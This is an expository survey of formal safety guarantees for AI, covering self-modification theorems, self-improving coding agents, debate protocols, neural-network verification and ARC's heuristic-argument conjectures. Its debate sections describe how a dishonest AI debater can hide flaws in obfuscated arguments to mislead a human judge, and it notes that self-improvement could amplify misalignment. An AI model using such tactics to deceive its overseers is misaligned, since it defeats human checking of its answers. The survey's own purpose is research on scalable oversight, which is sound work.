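The results are proved, but they guarantee very little about any particular day. If somebody replaced the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently, has poor convergence bounds and doesn't make decisions.

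### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Demski and colleagues try to use probabilistic self-trust to prove a theorem about self-modification. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and whose utility depends only on how it ends up behaving. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy leads to the same behaviour without it, and so is worth the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because the agent settles every future decision in advance, the theorem doesn't address whether an agent should trust a successor it can't predict.

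An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a green or red button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it believes its other press is red with probability above 2/3, red has the higher expected payoff each time. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green, so any theorem about it must assume that these situations don't arise.

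The main theorem for this kind of agent also assumes that each self-modification can change only one decision and cannot force another self-modification. In addition, the agent must know how valuable its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues consider this last assumption too strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

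They describe these results as "mathematical sketches". The conclusion is also limited, because an agent might still modify itself when it expects to lose nothing by doing so. An agent that preserves its goals will also preserve bad ones.

The extension of the theorem to agents with limited computing power is still a conjecture. Logical induction is the natural starting point, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would base its commitments on them. The agent also needs probabilities for statements about its own future beliefs, and those statements are far too long for it to have priced yet. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few extra conditions would be enough for a better theorem. These include that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, and that confidence in a general statement carries over to its instances.

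An anonymous draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the assumption about knowing the value of later choices. It correctly observes that if the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then self-modification looks better than the alternatives by at most ε. It then argues that a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero over time. This argument needs further assumptions, including, in the main version, that the odds of one decision don't depend on another. A guarantee about the average is also weak here, because a single early mistake could change the agent permanently.

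### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help one language model and hinder another. The system it describes instead tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

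After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on open-source software projects, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. Versions of the system without self-improvement or without the archive did worse. The improved code also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 percent of the tasks with it and 19 percent with the original code. One run took about two weeks.

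On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. Part of the gap between the two final scores may come from choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small sample, which tends to favour lucky ones.

The search also kept agents that a stricter rule would have rejected. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first. A Gödel machine could have made those changes only after proving that they would eventually help.

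This system replaces the Gödel machine's axioms with the assumption that an agent that scores better on programming tests is also better at improving itself. The tests don't measure whether later agents keep the same goals or stay safe. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that the process could amplify misalignment if the tests leave out important properties.

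Later systems extend the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. The original system had fixed rules for maintaining the archive and picking parents, and every change had to be a programming task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit its own self-modification procedure and that it improved in several domains.

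### Requiring a proof that nothing broke

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) returns to proof but requires proof of much less. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change to a running system and supplies evidence that the change meets a stated policy. A small trusted checker, the *gate*, admits the change only if the evidence is valid.

In Amin's main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the evidence is a Lean proof. The policy requires every change to be a *conservative extension*, roughly one that adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. The gate accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4) multiply the three numbers and return 24, because (+ 1 2) still returns 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system can also change the policy, but only through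 another gate one level up.

The system doesn't have to prove that its own proofs are reliable, because people decide in advance to trust Lean's kernel. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it leaves part of the system outside its own control. The policy also doesn't test whether a change is an improvement, since it would accept a useless addition and reject a bug fix that corrected an old result.

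## Guarantees for judging AI answers through debate

Amin's gate works because software can check a Lean proof. Most questions people ask an AI, such as whether a contract protects the buyer or whether a study's statistics are sound, have no proof that software can check. A person has to judge the answer, which may be too long or difficult for them to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to win debates in front of a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this claim as an empirical question, so it is a conjecture, but several theorems describe idealised debates in which the honest side wins.

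### One path through the tree

In the 2018 model, Alice defends an answer, Bob attacks it, and both have unlimited computing power. The human judge is modeled as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether a player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited.

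Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer. A small example shows why. Suppose Alice says the answer is yes and can argue L or R, and Bob has two possible replies to each. The judge would say yes after L and Bob's first reply, no after L and his second, and yes after R and either reply. The right answer is yes if Alice has an argument after which the judge would say yes whatever Bob replies. R is such an argument, so Alice argues R, Bob replies, and the judge looks only at that one ending. If the judge would say no after one of the replies to R, the right answer would be no, and Bob could win against either argument by choosing the reply that leads to a no.

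A debate of 20 moves with ten options each has 10^20 possible endings, but the judge looks at only one. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a game. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate, since the number of queries to the transcript need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

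Counting primes is a more concrete case. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 up. Bob points to the upper half, which has only two. Alice claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob points to 12–15. Alice then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob points to 14–15. Alice must name 14 or 15 as a prime, and the judge checks that single number. The same debate over all numbers of up to 100 digits takes about 333 rounds.

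But Bob had to know at every step which half contained the error. For 100-digit numbers, no realistic computer could work that out by counting.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played the game, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

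Suppose the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the answer. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and no known algorithm can do that efficiently on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right range, and he would need about 300 right guesses in a row to narrow the range down to a single factor.

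Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, since it looks so unlike an honest proof. But they found they could build hard-to-spot versions for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

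The judge can't reject a long argument just because Bob says it must contain an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the argument fails, either because the argument is still small enough for this or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

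### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step. It models human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers any question in one step but whose workings nobody can inspect. Some of the best-known theorems about checking the work of a single powerful prover fail when that work involves an oracle, but the work can still be checked when two provers compete.

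Suppose a computation that consults human judgement could settle a question in T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that two debaters can settle it with about T log T steps each, while the judge needs human judgement only a constant number of times, however large T is. One debater, Alice, writes out the entire computation. The other, Bob, names a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must be able to read selected parts of the transcript and question separate copies of the debaters.

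Real people disagree, so a second theorem lets the oracle give each answer with some probability. In one example, an AI reviews research on caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes a study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find one. The theorem requires a limit K on how strongly the final answer depends on such judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T.

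This theorem has a formal proof in Lean. The number of human judgements it requires is constant but large. With K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. The Lean version uses different constants, and neither set was designed to be practical.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, she would have to write documentation that already answers every plausible criticism. If the full argument has 10^20 steps, neither debater can complete it, even if both know the answer through shorter reasoning that people can't follow.

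*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols that use a single prover instead of two debaters. They require either that the computation tolerate errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers or that the oracle have a special algebraic structure.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts. Bob now only has to estimate the probability that each part is true, not find the flaw, and Alice bets against his estimates.

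1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches Alice's answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim, using Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule combines the results into a verdict on the claim. The bet pays according to the gap between the verdict and Bob's earlier probability.
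5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with much higher stakes.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement settles the last bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice makes a true claim and Bob gives it a probability of 0.3. Alice bets that this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim is true, she gains 0.7 times the stake. If they don't, Bob has underrated at least one subclaim, and Alice picks that one and bets again. If Bob keeps underrating subclaims, a person eventually settles the last bet in Alice's favor, and the stakes rise fast enough for that win to outweigh all her earlier losses.

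Now suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, though neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 99 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average gain from the obfuscated argument is therefore zero.

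### Stability, completeness and soundness

The honest example works only if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the claim. An argument is *stable* with factor ρ if the combined verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth.

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 90 published papers support it, and 60 of them do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to change the verdict. If Bob gives each paper a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. But if 100 subclaims must all be true, a 1 percent chance of error in each can add up to a 100 percent chance that the verdict is wrong, so ρ is 100.

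The theorem has two parts.

- *Completeness.* If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the honest argument is stable enough at every level, an honest Alice earns at least a certain positive amount on average, however powerful Bob is.
- *Soundness.* Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who limits Alice's average reward to roughly that amount times the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly.

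Lying therefore reduces Alice's reward. Both parts are averages over a set of questions, so an individual lie may still succeed.

The soundness proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting with equal odds for every combination of true and false subclaims. Whenever Alice has a bet that wins more than δ on average against these odds, the proof shifts them to make that bet less profitable. The starting odds are a bounded distance from the truth, so a bounded number of corrections is enough, and each one uses a copy of Alice's own strategy. Bob never needs to solve the hard subproblems, because his estimates only have to be good enough to keep Alice from winning more than δ on average.

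However, the 2025 bound allows Bob to be much larger than "comparable" suggests. It includes the factor 2^(2q)/δ², which is about 10 billion for ten subclaims (q = 10) and δ = 0.01. The construction proves that a suitable Bob exists, but it can't be carried out in practice because every correction requires the true answers. A suitable Bob would have to be found through training.

Only the completeness half of the guarantee uses stability. If an honest argument depends on 100 subclaims that are all true, Bob can pretend that exactly one is false and give each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice then gains only a hundredth of the stake by showing that any one of these estimates is wrong, which may not cover her earlier loss. If it doesn't, the debate is less useful because it fails to reward a true answer, but it still hasn't rewarded a false one.

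### The error in the first proof

The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability with *conditional* probabilities, Bob's probability for each subclaim given the results already drawn for the earlier ones. Its proof of the main theorem was wrong. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found the error and became co-authors. The corrected version of July 2026 uses *marginal* probabilities, the overall chances that each subclaim is true, as in the definition above.

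Suppose nine subclaims are all true and the majority decides the verdict. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the verdict is wrong less than one time in 1,000. But if he gives the first subclaim a 90 percent chance and copies its result for the other eight, the verdict is wrong one time in ten, even though each subclaim still has a 90 percent chance.

The old definition covers Bob's estimates only if they stay close to the truth after every possible run of earlier results, and these estimates don't when the first subclaim comes out "false". Yet in the printed proof, the honest Alice compares Bob's estimates with the truth only along the run that the protocol drew. The marginal definition allows the doubts to depend on each other in any way. In this example it gives a ρ of 1.8, so the verdict can be wrong at most 18 percent of the time.

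The 2025 theorem assumed a ρ of 1/2, so that doubts shrank from each level to the one above. But with the change to marginal probabilities, ρ can't be less than 1 if any set of errors could change the verdict, because Bob can always make those errors happen together. The 2025 paper's acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but the paper still contained this error.

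### A simpler protocol and a limit

The three correctors and Brown-Cohen then found a better protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the argument's ρ, which Li and colleagues show equals a known quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with the odds set so that if Alice's lies are enough to change the verdict, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. They repeat this for d levels, and a person judges the last subclaim.

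In the example of the 90 papers, Alice says that 60 support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 15 of those 60 don't support it, so a random pick from the 60 has at least a one in four chance of finding a paper that Alice misreported. With five such levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates give a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once, whereas the complete tree has 5.9 billion endings.

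Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together, and he doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. The guarantee also holds for each question separately rather than on average. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does, but the 2025 result was about a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training.

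They also prove that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. For an argument with d levels and a ρ of at least 4 at each, a checker that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8 × 4^d human judgements, or 819 for five levels. This holds even if the checker has access to the whole tree, provided that the tree's endings are all different questions. When every subclaim must be true, as in the false proof that a 600-digit number is prime, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and debate needs almost as many human judgements as checking them all.

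### What the theorems assume

All of these theorems are about a model, and three assumptions connect it to real debates.

The judge must be right about small questions. In the five-level example, a judge who wrongly rejects one true subclaim in 1,000 would make an honest Alice lose about five of the 4,700 debates. Bob catches a lying Alice at nearly the same rate, so the results wouldn't show whether Alice was honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem for random judgements tolerates disagreement among people, but it treats their average opinion as the truth. If most people believe any claim that sounds optimistic, Alice can choose subclaims that sound optimistic. It was an open problem in 2023 whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong about some questions, and the later protocols don't solve it.

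Human time is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to do most of the judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this substitution is risky. The experiment accounts for judges' prior beliefs, because a judge who already knows the answer can make a debate look effective. In *consultancy*, where a single expert argues for one answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 percent. In a comparison that didn't adjust for prior beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weak judges, but it covers only fields where researchers can verify the answers.

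Training must also reach the equilibrium. The theorems prove that honesty is rewarded, but not that the usual training methods will find honest strategies or a good enough Bob. The 2018 paper offered some early evidence from an experiment in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six of them. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The finding in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) fits the idea that lying is harder, though a model's beliefs can be false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth can use the transcript to disclose information that they shouldn't.

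Finally, real questions must have stable arguments, and the early human debates give some reason to doubt that they do. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest physics arguments. Each had about 30 nodes even with less than half of the tree expanded, and an error in any one of many nodes could have ruined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side at the end of a debate, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

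Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing each fragile judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. That makes the argument stable, but safety then depends on the evidence being independent. If 60 papers use the same faulty dataset, a majority of them can be wrong. The protocol can't detect this, and it is an open problem how a judge could do so in general.

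## Proofs and conjectures about trained neural networks

In debate, the judge evaluates only what an AI system writes. The system is a neural network, a long formula whose constants, the *weights*, stop changing when training ends. Anyone who has the weights can try to prove facts about the formula directly. These proofs don't require a theory of the network's goals, but so far they have been practical only for small networks and simple properties.

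### Intervals and branches

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

An example is a network with two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the network outputs their sum. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

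*Interval bound propagation* sends the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the specification. The true maximum is 1, because at least one neuron always outputs 0. The computed bound is higher because the method bounds each neuron separately, as if x could have a different value in each.

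*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

Modern verifiers start with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds proves that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, without splitting the problem into cases. In larger networks, linear bounds leave a gap between the computed bound and the true maximum, so a verifier picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes the bounds again.

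The number of cases can double with each such neuron, so 100 of them can produce about 10^30 cases. No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth on every network. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* points out that even deciding whether some input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### What verifiers can handle

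Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. In 2024, eight teams worked on 12 regular and 8 extended sets of problems, according to the organisers' report. One long-standing set concerns 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. A typical property is that the network's scores stay within a limit when the other aircraft is far away. Many other problems concern *local robustness*, which means that the network's label for a given image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Most of the networks had at most a few million weights, though the extended problems included an image classifier with about 138 million. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier may succeed on a large network over a tiny range of inputs and fail on a much smaller network over a wide range.

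Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Their inputs are also harder to enclose, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^500 prompts of 100 fragments, and these prompts don't form a simple range around one example. Nobody has formally specified what counts as a harmful answer.

Local robustness would not amount to safety even at that scale, since a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. A robustness proof also covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If each may change by up to 8/255 in either direction, the proof covers less than one part in 10^3,693 of all possible images. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but they include other photographs of the same object.

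### Shorter proofs through understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers are trained to output the largest of K numbers.

If each input has K = 4 numbers with 64 possible values each, there are about 16.8 million inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. But this proof becomes 64 times longer with each additional number, and for K = 20 it would need about 10^36 runs.

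A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the network works. The network's attention mechanism gives larger numbers more influence on the output, and other weights then copy the most influential number to the output. A proof can establish these two facts, group the inputs by a few features, such as the largest number and the next largest, and then bound only the worst case in each group.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and proofs based on a more accurate account of the network's mechanism gave tighter ones. Proof length is therefore a measure of understanding, because a short proof with a tight bound requires a correct explanation of how the network works. A long proof that runs every input can establish the network's accuracy without any explanation.

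Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

The main obstacle is noise, the many small effects left by training that follow no pattern anybody can describe. Suppose 100 of them each push an output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are effectively random, most of the pushes cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. A short proof has no room to treat each effect separately, so it must allow for all 100 pushing the same way, which gives a total of 1, or ten times as much. If the same thing happens in three successive layers, the proof may overstate the noise a thousandfold. Gross and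 colleagues found that these compounding errors were a key difficulty even in their tiny networks.

### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would accept the estimate of 0.1 without a proof. ARC uses the term *heuristic argument* for a method of estimation that treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revises the estimate.

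Counting twin primes, such as 11 and 13, is a good example of starting with an assumption of independence and then correcting it. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If whether n + 2 is prime were independent of whether n is, there would be about 6,250 twin pairs below a million. But a prime n above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,500. A prime n above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to about 9,400. Making the same correction for every larger prime gives about 8,250, compared with an actual count of 8,169.

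None of these steps proves anything about the count, and the first correction made the estimate worse even though it was based on a true fact. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument may have to be withdrawn when somebody learns something new.

Sampling is the usual way to estimate without proof, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to avoid it. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) considers whether more of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Sampling extends that 4 percent surplus to the whole range, which gives an estimate of 43 million. ARC's method presumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to be either, so its estimate is a surplus of 40. If the numbers behave like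 coin tosses, the true surplus is typically around 33,000 in one direction or the other, so ARC's estimate is far closer.

ARC's post says that the independence in this example was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of that hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. This confirms that over long ranges the surplus grows little faster than a random one would, which is what the estimate needs. It doesn't prove full independence, which is a stronger claim.

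The reason for banning extrapolation is safety. Training selects networks that look good on the cases people check, so a network may behave worse on the cases they don't. ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that the network behaves similarly on checked and unchecked cases, though ARC admits that it has no precise definition of the term.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

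Suppose the input x of the two-neuron network comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron's output then has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. One output is 0 whenever the other is positive, so their covariance is −0.16. Treating the neurons as independent would give their sum a variance of 0.68. Adding twice the covariance gives the exact variance, which rounds to 0.36.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a large network's expected output by working through it one layer at a time. The algorithm tracks means, then variances and covariances, then higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more time but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

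For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is about n times faster when n is large. The theorem requires independent random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and a target ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows.

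They also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event.

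These results are proved or measured for random weights, and trained weights are not random. Wu and colleagues sketch a way to separate trained weights into a structured part, which somebody would have to describe, and a remainder that the algorithm could treat as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced a more general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. It states, roughly, that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network's structure. If this is right, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games.

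The advice is the weak point. According to a 2026 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network wouldn't reveal them. ARC therefore hopes to record structure while training creates it. In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimates, but the contest too is about random networks rather than trained ones.

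### The no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that when a network does something very unlikely, there is a reason someone could identify. Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

A *reversible circuit* turns a string of bits into another string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs. Let the strings have 3n bits, and call a circuit *zero-avoiding* if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and an *advice string* π and has two properties:

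- For every zero-avoiding circuit C, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and applies a randomly chosen one of the 40,320 reversible three-bit operations to each group.

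If such a circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the strings, zero-avoidance would be an extraordinary coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each would have a chance of roughly 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such inputs is about 1,024, and the chance that there are none is about 10^−445. But some circuits are zero-avoiding for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice string could include this fact.

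The 99 percent clause allows the verifier to make some mistakes, and this allowance is necessary. By the same kind of estimate, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern has about a 37 percent chance of being zero-avoiding. The verifier must accept every such circuit that is zero-avoiding, but the untouched bits are the only structure the advice can describe, so the verifier will also accept some circuits of this kind that are not zero-avoiding.

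If the verifier could never be wrong, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That equation would mean that whenever no input makes a circuit output 1, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt it. The link comes from a small construction. Given any circuit D with a one-bit output, build a reversible circuit that carries an input x for D and a block of n further bits at the end. It leaves the block alone if D(x) = 1 and flips it otherwise. The new circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this last condition the wrong way round.)

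### What it would show about networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, say that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect them inside AI models. Either way the evidence would be indirect, because trained networks aren't random reversible circuits and the conjecture is only that advice exists. Its truth wouldn't help anyone find the advice, which need not make sense to a human reader.

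Dunbar and Aaronson bring the question closer to AI by replacing the circuit with a random neural network, and zero-avoidance with the property that no input in a given set makes every output negative. For this to be a surprising coincidence, the network's outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, but in a ReLU network they become more alike with depth. They show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the neuron's function is nonlinear and averages 0 over a bell curve. Subtracting ReLU's average, which is 0.40 in the two-neuron example, is enough to meet this condition. The result assumes that certain effects of finite width stay small, and it makes the question well posed without answering it. Aaronson doubts that the answer will favour ARC. He suspects that a network with the unlikely property would usually have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated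 reason".

Neyman, who works at ARC, reports that in experiments with small circuits, the reason for zero-avoidance was immediately obvious. This is weak support for the conjecture, since a small circuit has little room for a reason that is hard to find. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions, given a plausible extra assumption.

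### What would settle it

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast verifier either misses some zero-avoiding circuit or accepts too many random ones. Neyman notes that such a proof wouldn't have to exhibit a particular circuit that defeats a given verifier. Hilton, also of ARC, says the group would abandon the conjecture if zero-avoidance turned out not to be rare among random circuits, because the property would no longer be a coincidence that needs explaining.

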